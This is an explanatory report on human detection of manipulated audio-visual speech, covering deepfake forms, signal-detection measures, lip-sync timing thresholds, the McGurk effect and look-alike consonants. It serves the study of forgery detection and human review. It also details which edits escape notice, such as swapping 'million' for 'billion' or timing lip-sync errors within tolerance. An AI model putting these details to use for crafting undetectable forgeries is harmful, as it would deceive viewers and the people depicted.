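# How well people can spot mismatched or manipulated sound and picture, and what that means for human review

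## What cross-modal manipulation is and how detection is measured

Cross-modal manipulation means falsifying a recording by altering its sound, its picture or both, so that the two no longer match or falsely appear to match. The typical case is a video of a person talking. A forgery made with machine learning is usually called a "deepfake", a blend of "deep learning" and "fake". *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) traces the word to a Reddit user in 2017. A 1997 program for dubbing films had already fitted an actor's mouth to a new soundtrack. A viewer may catch a forgery through an audio-visual mismatch, a disagreement between sound and picture in timing, in the words spoken or in who is speaking. A perceptual check is a decision based on looking and listening, without outside evidence.

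On 17 February 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron and Indian prime minister Narendra Modi held a joint press conference in Mumbai. Within three days, a video circulating on X seemed to show Macron saying that France had lost a billion-dollar market for its Rafale fighter jets through the "inefficiency" of the Indian Air Force. The caption added that Macron "doesn't sound AI". In *Video Of French President Macron Targeting IAF’s Inefficiency Is Deepfake*, a fact check for the Indian site BOOM, Das (2026) traced the footage to the original livestream and found no such remark there or in the two governments' joint statement. Several detectors (software that scores a recording for signs of manipulation) also flagged the clip.

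### The main forms, and what each leaves to find

There are several ways to make Macron appear to say that sentence. The simplest is an audio splice, which lays new speech over unchanged video. CyberPeace's *AI-Generated Audio Falsely Attributed to Dharmendra Pradhan in Viral Video* describes a pure example, in which the pictures were identical to those in a video the Indian politician had posted in June 2026 and only the speech differed. The lips still form the old sentence, so they start and stop at the wrong moments and make the wrong shapes. This can be hard to notice because several speech sounds share one visible mouth shape, or viseme (p, b and m all close the lips), and because people tolerate a small gap between sound and picture, within what psychologists call the temporal binding window. If the new voice is a stranger's, the voice and face are also mismatched.

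A cloned voice reduces that last mismatch. VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checking outlet, found a video of Donald Trump's address about the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in which a clone of his voice had been added to make him appear to urge Filipinos to fight for their country. His mouth did not match the words. Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) distinguish two cloning techniques in *What I See is What I Hear*. Text-to-speech generates a new utterance from a script in an imitation of the target's voice. Voice conversion changes whose voice is heard in an existing recording but keeps the words and their timing. If a forger converts the speech already on a video, the lips still match the words, and the only mismatch is that the voice does not belong to the face, which someone who has never heard the speaker is unlikely to notice.

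In a lip-sync deepfake, software regenerates the mouth region of the original video to match replacement speech. Because developers train these systems to synchronize lips and sound, they correct the faults that reveal an audio splice. The Kyiv Post examined a fake White House briefing that contained both forms. A reporter's question was out of sync with his lips, while the invented reply from the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, seemed to match hers.

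A small comparison in *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (Zong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harder a replaced soundtrack is to detect when the mouth is regenerated to match. The researchers replaced the soundtracks of real speech videos with audio from either the same speaker or someone else, then either left the picture alone or regenerated the mouth with a program named Wav2Lip. Ten observers caught 87% of the audio splices with a stranger's voice and 88% of those with the speaker's own, but only 37% and 35% of the corresponding lip-sync deepfakes. A test of ten people in their twenties watching clips of under seven seconds can't establish a general detection rate, but the drop is large. Whose voice it was made almost no difference, so the observers were probably judging by the mouth.

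The mismatches that remain after the repair are subtler. The mouth prepares for the next sound while it is still making the present one, and speakers differ in how they do this. Zong and colleagues built a detector that looks for local disturbances in how these mouth movements fit the sounds. Fact-checkers and the experts they consulted have also found signs beyond the lips. Analysts quoted in Full Fact's *Is a viral clip of JFK disagreeing with Israeli policy real* noticed body movements unrelated to the phrasing, as well as slightly mistimed lips and an oddly smooth mouth. An expert in AAP FactCheck's *Trump 'cokehead' attack on Zelenskiy is a deepfake* said Trump's glances at his notes did not fit the words, because he would usually ad-lib a phrase such as "clever Elon" rather than read it. In a doctored Macron interview, Full Fact spotted footage that seemed to repeat and run backwards.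 All of these people were examining clips already under suspicion, so their remarks show that there were signs to find, but not how often an ordinary viewer would find them.

A face swap puts one person's face on a video of someone else's performance. Pasternak and colleagues made theirs from a single photograph of the target and kept the original head movements. Had the Mumbai forger worked this way, an actor would have spoken the sentence on camera and the software would have given him Macron's face. The lip movements would match the words and their timing, because they all come from one real utterance. The voice would be the actor's, unless the forger converted it as well. In *BabelFake* (2026), a test collection that pairs face swaps and lip-sync methods with real and cloned voices, people judged the output of two face-swap programs to be real exactly half the time. The most deceptive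 voice-cloning method varied with the picture it was paired with.

Often a forger needs only one word. Cai, Stefanov and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Really Mean That?*, pointed out that a small edit can invert the meaning of a whole video, and Cai, Hayat and colleagues (2023), in *AV-Deepfake1M*, automated the procedure:

1. A speech recogniser transcribes a real video.
2. A language model, with instructions to reverse the meaning, chooses words to replace, insert or delete, one for every ten seconds or part of ten seconds.
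3. A voice generator speaks the new word, and the pipeline matches its loudness to the original and puts the background noise back.
4. A lip-sync program regenerates the mouth for that moment.

Some clips in the collection have only the sound altered and some only the picture, which creates a mismatch lasting a fraction of a second. When both are altered, there may be almost no mismatch. The sound also has little noticeable seam where it was edited. The method in *PartialEdit* (2025) generates the new word in its context, then cuts it out and pastes it into the untouched recording, so everything around it is authentic. In *Detecting the Undetectable* (2025), 17 listeners rated edited speech and had more trouble noticing words that a model had filled in from context than words from older cut-and-paste editing.

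Cai and colleagues also tested their one-word edits on 25 people with experience of video manipulation. On a set that was half fake, 68.6% of their answers were right. They also had to mark where the edit was, and scored 1.9 out of 100 on a measure that counts a mark only if it overlaps the true edit by at least half. Since hardly anyone could locate the edited word, many of the correct "fake" answers must have come from general suspicion or luck.

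The last form starts without a recording. Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, both from 2025, generate sound and picture together, as *MVAD* (2025) describes, so neither track is an original that the other could contradict. The two tracks can still fail to match. Raters in *Omni-Judge* (2026) gave synchronisation 3.41 for Sora 2 and 3.60 for Veo 3, against 4.32 and 4.49 for picture quality, and the examples include speech without lip movement and typing sounds without moving hands. These mismatches are generation errors, which better generators make less often. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested the picture alone. They showed 87 people silent clips, half of them real, and the viewers recognised only 43% of those generated from a text prompt.

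### Hits, false alarms and leanings

In a typical detection test, a judge watches a set of clips and calls each one authentic or manipulated. The hit rate is the share of manipulated clips that the judge calls manipulated, and the false-alarm rate is the share of authentic clips that the judge calls manipulated. Accuracy is the share of all clips that the judge labels correctly. It depends on prevalence, which is the share of clips in the set that are manipulated. Chance is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 50% when half the clips are manipulated. A judge who calls every clip in such a set manipulated also scores 50%, with a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so the hit rate has to be read together with the false-alarm rate.

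Signal detection theory, the standard framework for such judgements, combines the two rates in two ways:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into the point on the bell curve below which that percentage of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, where each further percentage point is harder to gain. Sensitivity, d', measures how well the judge separates manipulated from authentic clips, and is 0 for someone who calls both kinds fake equally often. The criterion, c, measures which answer the judge leans towards, and is negative for "fake" and positive for "real". Both formulas assume that how fake the clips seem follows a bell curve for each kind, and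 that the two curves have the same width.

Take two invented reviewers, each with 100 clips, of which 50 are fake.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 50% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| d' | 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 | 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 |
| c | −0.64 | +0.64 |
| Fakes let through | 5 | 25 |
| Authentic clips rejected | 25 | 5 |

Reviewers A and B have the same accuracy, 70%, and are equally good at telling fake from real, but A rejects half of all authentic footage and B misses half of the forgeries. A court and a bank's fraud desk would not want the same reviewer. Accuracy can also hide a difference in skill. A third reviewer with 70% hits and 30% false alarms also scores 70%, but has a lower d' of 1.05. A and B would reach about 74% if they did not lean toward one answer.

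Real groups differ in the same ways. Pasternak and colleagues had 80 people judge 30 clips each, half of them manipulated. The 31 hearing participants had a hit rate of 87.1% and a false-alarm rate of 11.2%, giving a d' of 2.35 and a c of 0.04, which indicates almost no bias. The 49 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants caught nearly as many fakes (82.5%) but also called 29.7% of the authentic clips fake. Their d' was 1.47 and their c was −0.20, a bias toward answering "fake". *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023) found the opposite bias in more than 3,000 people, who judged most items to be human-made although half were not.

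Calculating d' and c can also correct a first impression. Observers in the study by Zong and colleagues detected only 35% of lip-sync deepfakes, which is below chance, but they wrongly rejected only about 8% of the real clips. That gives a d' of about 1.0 and a c of about 0.9, so they could tell the two apart to some extent but were strongly biased towards answering "real". Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that their viewers tended to assume AI, but the viewers called 57% of the generated clips and 36% of the real ones AI, which puts c slightly on the side of "real". The conclusion is plausible only for nature scenes, where viewers took about half of the real clips for AI.

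Calibration is how closely confidence tracks correctness. When a well-calibrated judge is 80% sure, they are right about 80% of the time. In the study by Pasternak and colleagues, hearing participants were better calibrated than deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, with an average gap between confidence and correctness of about 2 percentage points compared with 10.

### Kinds of evidence

Somoray and colleagues reviewed 40 studies of human deepfake detection and judged them too varied in design and measurement to combine into one estimate. The meaning of a detection score depends on how the study was designed.

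Laboratory experiments on perception take ordinary speech and introduce a known fault, such as a delay or a wrong syllable. They can show what people are able to perceive under good conditions, when nobody is trying to hide the fault. Detection experiments use actual forgeries, and most tell participants that some clips are fake. They are the best source of hit and false-alarm rates, but they are a poor guide to how well people detect fakes without warning. Some researchers have not mentioned the manipulation beforehand and have asked afterwards whether viewers noticed anything. Detection rates in those studies ranged from 0% to 83.5%, though they may leave out viewers who had doubts but didn't mention them.

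Comparisons between people and detection software are informative when both judge the same clips, though using different clips or software can change which performs better. Experiments on training, or on corrective feedback as in *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), can show that the aid changes people's judgements if there is a control group. Six of the experiments that Somoray and colleagues reviewed had no control group, and none followed up with participants later.

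Records from outside the laboratory show how people judge material they chose to examine. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) analyses comments from a Reddit forum where users debate whether posts are real. Of the comments that mentioned sound, 74% concluded that the post was AI-generated, compared with 53% of all comments. These percentages measure only what commenters concluded, because calculating hit rates requires knowing which posts were fake.

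## Experiments on timing: how early or late sound can be before people notice

In the simplest audio-visual mismatch, the words and mouth movements are both genuine, but the sound runs ahead of or behind the picture. Since at least 1980, psychologists have measured how large this gap can get before viewers notice, mostly to learn how the brain combines hearing and sight. They usually report the width of the temporal binding window, the range of gaps over which people perceive sound and picture as simultaneous.

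### Measuring the window

The standard method is the simultaneity-judgement task, in which a person watches many short clips and decides for each whether sound and picture came at the same time. Gijbels, Lalonde and colleagues (2025), in *Synchrony perception of audiovisual speech is a reliable, yet individual construct*, ran it on spoken words like this:

1. They took recordings of women saying single words and made eight versions of each, with the sound on time or 50, 100, 150, 200, 300, 400 or 500 milliseconds (ms) late.
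2. A participant watched one version, picked at random, and pressed one key for "same time" or another for "different times".
3. This went on until the participant had judged 20 words at each delay.
4. The researchers worked out the share of "same time" answers at each delay and fitted a smooth falling curve to them.
5. They took the delay at which the curve passes through 50% as the width of that person's window.

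The curve is a logistic function:

P("same time") = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × delay))

The number a sets how high the curve starts, and b sets how steeply it falls. The curve passes 50% where a − b × delay equals zero, so the window is a/b wide. An invented participant with a = 4 and b = 0.02 per millisecond would answer "same time" 98% of the time with no delay, 88% at 100 ms and 12% at 300 ms, and her window would be 4/0.02 = 200 ms wide. Many researchers put the edge at 75% instead of 50%, which would narrow her window to 145 ms, so a published width is hard to interpret without knowing the cut-off.

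When experimenters test both early and late sound, the "same time" answers form a hump, often with a flat top. The window runs from the hump's early edge to its late edge.

Gijbels and colleagues tested only late sound, and played the words amid a babble of four other voices. Among the 17 adults they analysed, the windows for real words ranged from 125 to 378 ms. When participants repeated the task within a month, their windows changed by an average of only 4 ms, and the variance between people was about five times the variance between one person's two sessions. This suggests that some people are consistently better than others at noticing late sound. But equipment may account for part of the difference, because everyone used their own computer at home, and a computer that plays sound slightly late will probably still do so a month later.

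Van Wassenhove, Grant and Poeppel (2007), in *Temporal window of integration in auditory-visual speech perception*, tested 43 people on single syllables with the sound up to 467 ms early or late. Some of the syllables did not match the lips, which produces the McGurk effect, an illusion in which people hear a third syllable. The illusion prevailed from 30 ms early to 170 ms late. People judged sound and picture to be simultaneous over a similar window, about 200 ms wide and longer on the late side. Van Wassenhove's doctoral thesis, *Cortical dynamics of auditory-visual speech* (2004), describes these experiments in full and gives the limits for syllables that did match the lips. People answered "same time" about as often as at perfect synchrony from 73 ms early to 131 ms late for "da", and from 80 ms early to 123 ms late for "ta". These limits mark where answers start to change, so they are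 stricter than a 50% cut-off, and many people still accept clips somewhat beyond them.

### The broadcasters' limits, frame by frame

Television engineers have studied the same problem because broadcasting equipment processes sound and picture separately and can delay one more than the other. *Relative timing of sound and vision for broadcasting* (International Telecommunication Union recommendation BT.1359, 1998) draws on viewer tests in Japan, Switzerland and Australia. On average, viewers could detect an error when the sound was about 45 ms early or 125 ms late, and found it objectionable at about 90 ms early or 185 ms late. The test conditions it lists make errors easier to notice, with a newsreader whose lips are easy to see and at least 15 assessors, some of them experts, who rate how badly the error impairs the picture and sound.

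Each frame of video lasts 40 ms at 25 frames per second. For an editor who moves a soundtrack by whole frames, the ITU averages work out as follows.

| Shift | Sound early | Sound late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame (40 ms) | unnoticed | unnoticed |
| 2 frames (80 ms) | noticeable | unnoticed |
| 3 frames (120 ms) | objectionable | unnoticed, just |
| 4 frames (160 ms) | objectionable | noticeable |
| 5 frames (200 ms) | objectionable | objectionable |

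Individuals vary widely around the averages. The participant with the widest window in the study by Gijbels and colleagues would have accepted a delay of nine frames about half the time.

This tolerance helps people who make lip-sync deepfakes, because most viewers will not notice if the software moves the lips two or three frames too soon. It helps much less with audio splices, where the gap between sound and picture changes from one syllable to the next. This is consistent with the high detection rate for splices that Zong and colleagues found.

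A noticeable delay is also weak evidence of forgery. The ITU allows a total error of 90 ms early or 185 ms late, well past the point where people notice, so a genuine broadcast can be noticeably out of sync and still within the limits. Faulty equipment is an ordinary explanation for sound that lags by four frames.

### Why late sound passes more easily

People tolerate late sound better than early sound, and researchers disagree about why. Light travels faster than sound, so a distant speaker's voice arrives after the sight of the lips, but at 10 metres the difference is only about 30 ms. Schwartz and Savariaux (2014), in *No, There Is No 150 ms Lead of Visual Speech*, consider this far too little to explain the asymmetry. According to *Surmising synchrony of sound and sight*, the brain also needs about 50 ms to process a visual signal but only 10 ms to process a sound, so a sound that arrives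 40 ms after the picture should register at the same moment. The middle of the ITU's undetected range is also 40 ms on the late side, but this is weak evidence because both figures are rounded averages.

Another explanation is that listeners may have learned to expect the picture first, because speakers often move their mouths before they make a sound. Researchers came to disagree about how large this lead is. Chandrasekaran and colleagues reported that mouth movements precede the voice by 100 to 300 ms, and neuroscientists then adopted 150 ms as the typical figure.

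Schwartz and Savariaux object that the figure compares two different events. In their analogy, a hammer's downward stroke is visible well before the bang, but the bang coincides exactly with the hammer meeting the table. Similarly, a person about to say "pa" after a pause first closes the lips silently, and the sound comes only when the lips open. The lead is long when measured from the start of the closing. In the middle of a sentence, however, the speaker is already making a sound when the lips begin to close, so the closing is audible as well as visible.

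To test this, they filmed a French speaker wearing blue make-up on the lips so that software could trace the lip contours every 20 ms. The speaker said eight syllables six times, either separately or run together. With separate syllables, the picture led by 200 to 400 ms. When the speaker ran them together, the gap in loudness cues ranged from the picture leading by 70 ms to the sound leading by 20 ms. The sound came first in syllables such as "ka" and "ga", where the tongue makes the consonant before the lips visibly move.

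This is one speaker and one vowel, and natural speech varies more. A person about to say "oo" may round the lips 100 to 300 ms ahead, during the preceding consonants. Allowing for such cases, Schwartz and Savariaux estimate that in normal speech the sound can lead by up to 40 ms and the picture by up to 200 ms. This range is close to the window that van Wassenhove and colleagues found, and Schwartz and Savariaux speculate that people acquire the window by learning the range. They cite research on children that gives this idea some support. The window stays roughly symmetrical, at about 200 ms each way, until at least the age of 11, and tolerance of early sound shrinks to about 100 ms only after that. If the asymmetry came from a difference in the speed of nerves, it would not obviously take that long to appear.

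### Why the thresholds disagree

Other experiments have given quite different limits. *Assessing the effect of physical differences in the articulation* (Vatakis, Maragos and colleagues, 2012) reviews several of them. Dixon and Spitz (1980) showed people a man reading prose, let the sound drift away from the picture by 51 ms every second, and asked them to respond as soon as they noticed. On average, they responded when the sound was 131 ms early or 258 ms late, or three whole frames early and six late. Grant and colleagues also used sentences, but asked participants to choose between two presentations. Those participants noticed errors once the sound was 50 ms early or 220 ms late.

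Part of the difference must come from the tasks. In Dixon and Spitz's experiment, the drift continued while people decided, so someone who took a second to respond added 51 ms to the result. A forced choice between two presentations also prevents a cautious person from repeatedly answering "same time". A delay can do harm before anyone reports it. In a study by McGrath and Summerfield, sentences in noise became harder to understand once the sound was 160 ms late.

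The window also depends on the material. Vatakis and colleagues note that it tends to be wider for speech than for simple flashes and bursts of sound. Picture quality affects it too, which matters for suspect clips because they often circulate as poor copies. In *Causal inference of asynchronous audiovisual speech*, Magnotti, Ma and Beauchamp (2013) showed students recorded words at 15 gaps between sound and picture, with the picture either sharp or heavily blurred. When the picture was sharp and the words were easy to lip-read, such as "doubt" and "loan", about 90% of answers were "synchronous" for sound between 67 and 133 ms late. When the same words were blurred, the rate of "synchronous" answers was high from no delay to 267 ms, which is more than six frames.

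Even with the same task and clips, the width of a person's window depends on both how precisely they register timing and how large a gap they are willing to tolerate, which resembles the criterion in a detection test. Cary, Lahdesmaki and Badde (2024), in *Audiovisual simultaneity windows reflect temporal sensory uncertainty*, separated the two by fitting a model to the answers of 40 people, who judged the timing of flashes and tones while films played around them. People who registered timing less precisely also tolerated larger gaps. This is sensible for someone who knows their measurements are unreliable, but it makes them even more likely to miss a real delay.

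### One source or two

How large a gap should a sensible observer excuse? The causal-inference model treats this as a problem of deciding what caused the sound and the picture. Either both came from one source, such as one person talking, or they came from two unrelated sources. Sound and picture from one source usually arrive close together, whereas those from two sources can be almost any distance apart. The brain weighs the possibilities using Bayes' rule, which combines how well each explains the gap with how likely each seemed beforehand:

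P(one source | gap) = p × f₁(gap) / [p × f₁(gap) + (1 − p) × f₂(gap)]

Here p is the prior, the probability of one source before the observer considers the gap. The functions f₁ and f₂ give how probable that gap is if there is one source or two. In the simplest version both are bell curves centred on zero, and they differ only in their spread s (the standard deviation):

f(gap) = 1 / (s√(2π)) × e^(−gap² / 2s²)

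Suppose the spread, including the observer's own timing errors, is 80 ms for one source and 250 ms for two, and the observer perceives a gap of 120 ms. Then f₁ is about 0.00162 and f₂ about 0.00142, so the gap barely favors one source over two. If the prior probability of one source is 0.5, the posterior probability is 0.00162 / (0.00162 + 0.00142), or about 0.53. If the prior is 0.8, the posterior is about 0.82.

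The edge of the window also depends on the observer's prior belief that the sound and picture share a source. An observer with a prior of 0.5 switches to "two sources" when the gap passes about 127 ms. One with the same sight and hearing but a prior of 0.8 does not switch until about 190 ms. Someone who watches a politician's face and hears a voice talking about politics has good reason to start with a high prior.

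Magnotti and colleagues tested a fuller version of the model, in which the observer's timing errors vary from one viewing to the next. This variation explains why the same person gives different answers to the same clip, and why the answers form a slope rather than a sudden drop. They fitted the model to 16 students and then to 21 others. After a penalty for the number of adjustable quantities, it fitted every person better than the symmetrical bell curve that many researchers use. The fitted spreads were 65 ms for one source and 126 ms for two. The average prior was 0.58, a slight lean towards one source.

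García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2015), in *Visual and Auditory Components in the Perception of Asynchronous Audiovisual Speech*, reanalysed the data from the first 16 students, and a statistical test of fit rejected the model for eight of them. The predicted curve for any one set of clips also depends on only three quantities (the timing error and the two edges of the window), but the model derives these from five, so infinitely many combinations of priors and spreads give exactly the same curve. Fitting all the clips together did not fix this. Their preferred model, which has no prior, failed the test for only one student. In this model, sound and picture each take a variable time to register, and people answer "same time" when the difference is too small for them to detect.

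The criticism means that 0.58 does not measure what the students believed. Expectations may still matter, and Cary and colleagues cite separate evidence that explicitly telling people what to count as simultaneous changes the width of the window. But these experiments do not show how much wider the window becomes when a viewer trusts a recording.

### Recalibration and training

People also get used to a delay. In *Exposure to asynchronous audiovisual speech extends the temporal window for audiovisual integration*, Navarra, Vatakis and colleagues had participants watch a speaker pronounce a list of words with the sound 300 ms late while judging the order of separate sounds and visual signals. With the late speech, participants needed a longer gap between these separate signals, too, to tell which came first.

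Li, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Precision-based causal inference modulates audiovisual temporal recalibration*, examined how adaptation to a delay between sound and picture depends on the size of the delay. In each of nine sessions, nine people saw and heard 250 simple pairs of signals, separated by a constant gap of up to 700 ms. Afterwards, the gap that they perceived as simultaneous had moved towards the one they had been exposed to. This shift, known as recalibration, grew with the gap at first and then levelled off or shrank. Causal inference would explain this pattern, because the brain attributes signals with a large gap to separate sources and so has nothing to correct. A causal-inference model also fitted the data best of the six models compared. By this account, viewers adapt more fully to a small steady lag, relative to its size, than to a large one. A reviewer who has spent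 the morning on slightly late video may therefore well miss a slightly late forgery in the afternoon, although the study did not test whether people could spot forgeries.

Training with feedback can instead narrow the window within which people judge sound and picture to be simultaneous. Bruns, Paumen and Röder (2025), in *Perceptual training of audiovisual simultaneity judgments generalizes across spatial locations*, gave 33 people 360 practice trials. In each trial, they picked the synchronous one of two flash-and-noise pairs and got immediate feedback. All the practice pairs came from one side, left or right. A day later, the average window had narrowed from 234 to 195 ms on the practised side and from 221 to 193 ms on the other. Most of the narrowing was on the late-sound side, so it would mainly help people spot a lagging soundtrack. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement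 may come from repeating the test, although repetition alone did not narrow the windows that Gijbels and colleagues measured.

The gain from practice is less clearly useful outside the exercise. Bruns and colleagues cite earlier work in which practice on flashes and beeps did not carry over to speech, or vice versa. Horsfall, Wuerger and Meyer (2021), in *Narrowing of the Audiovisual Temporal Binding Window Due To Perceptual Training*, trained people on either bright or dim flashes. Only those who practised on bright flashes improved, and only with bright flashes. Their whole improvement could have come from being stricter about what they called simultaneous, rather than from perceiving timing better. But Zerr, Freihorst and colleagues (2019), in *Brief Sensory Training Narrows the Temporal Binding Window*, report a lasting benefit for understanding speech. The safest choice for reviewers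 of talking videos is to practise on talking videos.

### What the participants were looking for

Nearly all these thresholds come from people who knew the timing might be wrong and were asked to judge it. Many of the clips were single words or syllables, which have a clear beginning where sound and picture can be compared. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana note that in continuous speech, a delay is noticeable only at moments. Ordinary viewers are following what the speaker means and have no reason to check the lips, so they probably miss longer delays than the ones in the table.

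In the first of van Wassenhove's two experiments, nobody told the participants that the timing varied, and they had only to report which syllable they heard. When asked about the task afterwards, all of them said they had noticed that sound and picture were out of step in some clips. But they had watched about 300 clips of the same face, wearing headphones in a quiet, dimly lit room, and the sound was sometimes almost half a second out. Their answers show that people can notice large errors without being told to look for them, but not whether anyone would notice a four-frame lag in a clip seen once on a phone.

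## Experiments on content and identity: wrong words and wrong voices

A soundtrack can be in sync with the picture but contain different words from those the speaker is mouthing, or another person's voice. Psychologists study both mismatches by dubbing one real recording onto another, much as someone making an audio splice would.

### The McGurk effect

In 1976, the psychologists Harry McGurk and John MacDonald dubbed a voice repeating "ba-ba" onto a film of a face repeating "ga-ga". About 98% of adults and 80% of preschool children reported "da-da", which was on neither track, according to the review *Visual Influences on Auditory Behavioral, Neural, and Perceptual Processes*. McGurk and MacDonald continued to experience the illusion even though they knew that the tracks differed.

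Researchers disagree about why people hear "da". The usual explanation is that the brain combines what it hears and sees into a sound in between, since speakers make "b" with the lips, "g" at the back of the mouth and "d" between the two. Gonzales, Backer and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Mechanisms Underlying the McGurk Illusion*, suggest that people may instead hear the syllable they think they see. When they showed people silent clips of syllables that are hard to identify by sight, such as "ga", people usually answered "da" or "ta". Either way, seeing a speaker's mouth can make people mishear a clear recording.

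Later experimenters have found the illusion less dependable. In *The McGurk effect is similar in native Mandarin Chinese and American English speakers* (2025), 162 people from China and 145 from the United States watched nine such clips, and experienced the illusion 48% and 44% of the time. The weakest clip produced it in 14% of viewings and the strongest in 83%. Some people in each group never experienced it and others always did. The average was only 23% among the 80 Japanese participants in *The noisy encoding of disparity model predicts perception of the McGurk effect* (2024), who watched 15 clips. The original 98% is therefore a poor guide to how often lips overrule sound in general. Part of the variation between people has to do with how well they can see where in the mouth a speaker makes a sound, as Brown, Hedayati and colleagues (2018) found in *What accounts for individual differences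 in susceptibility to the McGurk effect?*

Software can make the same mistake. In *A deep neural network model of audiovisual speech recognition reports the McGurk effect* (2026), a speech-recognition program that uses both sound and lip movements misreported the dubbed syllables 59% of the time, compared with 56% for 100 people. The error may come from combining two sources that normally agree, rather than from something specific to human hearing.

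### Whether people notice the conflict

Someone who hears "da" may or may not notice that the lips and the sound disagree. Most experimenters can't tell, because they ask only which syllable people heard. Someone who notices the mismatch but reports the sound gives the same answer as someone who notices nothing. When Jiang and Bernstein asked their participants about mismatches at the end of an experiment, at least half said they had detected some.

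For *Perception of incongruent audiovisual English consonants*, Lalonde and Werner (2019) filmed a speaker with theatre training saying 23 English consonants, each before three different vowels, and dubbed every consonant onto every other one. They lined up the starts of the sounds, so timing gave few clues to a mismatch. After each clip, participants typed the syllable they perceived, or "QQ" if the sound and the lips did not match. Each of the eight people in the main analysis judged 7,935 clips.

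Participants noticed the mismatch in 59% of the mismatched clips and reported one in 4% of the matched clips. This gives a d' of about 2.0 and a c of about 0.8, meaning they could clearly tell the two apart but leaned towards accepting the clip. When they missed the mismatch, they usually reported the syllable on the soundtrack. They reported the syllable on the lips in only 1% of mismatched clips, and some other syllable, as in the McGurk effect, in 6%. Even for the standard McGurk pairs, they reported a mismatch far more often than they experienced the illusion.

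Several features of the experiment made mismatches easier to notice, and Lalonde and Werner accept that these may have raised the figure. Participants had been told that some clips would not match, and 22 out of every 23 did not. The sound also came through a single earphone, away from the face. However, the false-alarm rate was only 4%, lower than it would have been if participants had been answering "mismatch" freely. Two of the eight participants noticed far fewer mismatches than the rest. One of them was also the worst lip-reader, identifying 24% of consonants by sight, while everyone else identified at least 37%.

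People can also perceive a conflict in content as a timing problem. *Perception of temporal synchrony not a prerequisite for multisensory integration* (2024) found that participants were much less likely to judge a clip synchronous when the heard and seen syllables conflicted, as van Wassenhove and colleagues had found earlier. A reviewer who misses a wrong word may therefore still feel that the clip is slightly out of sync, and could wrongly blame a slow connection.

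### Words that look the same

Some wrong words match the mouth movements in a video. If a forger lays "pat" over a video of someone saying "bat", every mouth shape is still correct, because for both words a speaker closes the lips, opens them for the vowel and then raises the tongue for the "t". The vocal folds start vibrating sooner for "b" than for "p", but this happens inside the throat. "Mat" looks the same too, because a viewer cannot see air passing through the nose.

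Lalonde and Werner worked out which consonants share a viseme by playing the clips without sound and recording viewers' mistakes. They grouped consonants that people confused with one another, and required at least 70% of the answers for consonants in each group to be consonants from that same group. Before the vowel "ah", the 23 consonants formed nine groups.

| Consonants that look alike before "ah" | Words a viewer could confuse by sight |
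|---|---|
| p, b, m | pat, bat, mat |
| f, v | fan, van |
| th as in "thigh", th as in "thy" | thigh, thy |
| sh, ch, j, zh | sheep, cheap, jeep |
| s, z, t, d | sip, zip, tip, dip |
| k, g, h, y, n | cot, got, hot, yacht, knot |
| w | none |
| r | none |
| l | none |

The example words are illustrations, and the groups can change with the vowel. There were only six groups before "oo", probably because rounded lips hide more of the tongue. The closed-lip group was the most consistent. At least 95% of the answers to "p", "b" and "m" were one of those three consonants, whatever the vowel.

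"Million" and "billion" differ only in their first consonant, and both begin with closed lips, so an audio splice that replaces one with the other can change a sum of money a thousandfold without creating a wrong mouth shape. Few edits will be this easy to hide, since most changes of meaning need a word that looks different on the lips.

People's ability to notice a wrong consonant followed these groups closely. Lalonde and Werner's participants reported a mismatch more than three times as often when the two consonants came from different groups. To predict their answers, the researchers adapted an existing model of speech perception, which multiplies two numbers for each possible answer:

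support for an answer = how often the sound alone leads to it × how often the lips alone lead to it

If the support for every answer is zero, no consonant fits both tracks and the model predicts that people will report a mismatch. When the sound of "pat" is played over the lips of "bat", the sound suggests "p" and the lips suggest "p", "b" and "m" about equally, so "p" fits both. When the sound of "cat" is played over the same lips, the sound suggests "k" but the lips never do, so nothing fits. The model overestimated the share of mismatch reports by about 28%. People evidently accepted some pairs that their own responses to the sound and the lips separately would have ruled out.

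What people see can also change the word they hear. When the sound was "th" as in "thin" and the lips formed "f", participants reported "f" 72% of the time, compared with 21% for the sound alone. A forger who altered only the picture might make many listeners hear "three" as "free", although the rest of the sentence would often reveal the original word.

Reading words from the lips alone is hard. Lalonde and Werner's participants identified 38% of consonants by sight, compared with 93% by ear. In *Cortical tracking of formant modulations derived from silently presented lip movements*, 39 people wrote down what they understood from silent videos and got 61% of numbers, 31% of words and 9% of sentences right. Individuals differ greatly. The review *Neural pathways for visual speech perception* reports that adults with normal hearing identified between zero and 75% of the words in sentences,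 but at most 24% of isolated words that rhymed with several others. The good lip-readers presumably used the rest of the sentence to guess words they could not identify by sight.

These figures understate how well viewers can catch a wrong word. A lip-reader has to find the right word among thousands, whereas someone who hears the soundtrack only has to check whether the mouth could be saying the word they heard. That is why the participants who could name just 38% of consonants by sight still noticed 59% of the mismatches.

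### Dubbed films and the case for sharp-eyed viewers

Audiences of dubbed films spend hours watching mouths that do not match the words, and seem to mind less than one might expect. *Dubbing in Practice* (Brannon, Virkar and Thompson, 2022) describes an eye-tracking study by Di Giovanni and Romero-Fresco, who report a "dubbing effect" in which viewers unconsciously avoid looking at the mouth when the dubbed speech does not fit the lips.

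Viewers who look away from the mouth in a dubbed film cannotnotice that its movements are wrong, so the same behavior would help an audio splice go unnoticed. But people can hardly avoid something they have not registered, so these viewers may instead sense the mismatch early and look elsewhere to enjoy the film. Either way, they have agreed to watch a dub, and people who believe they are watching an original recording have no such reason to look away.

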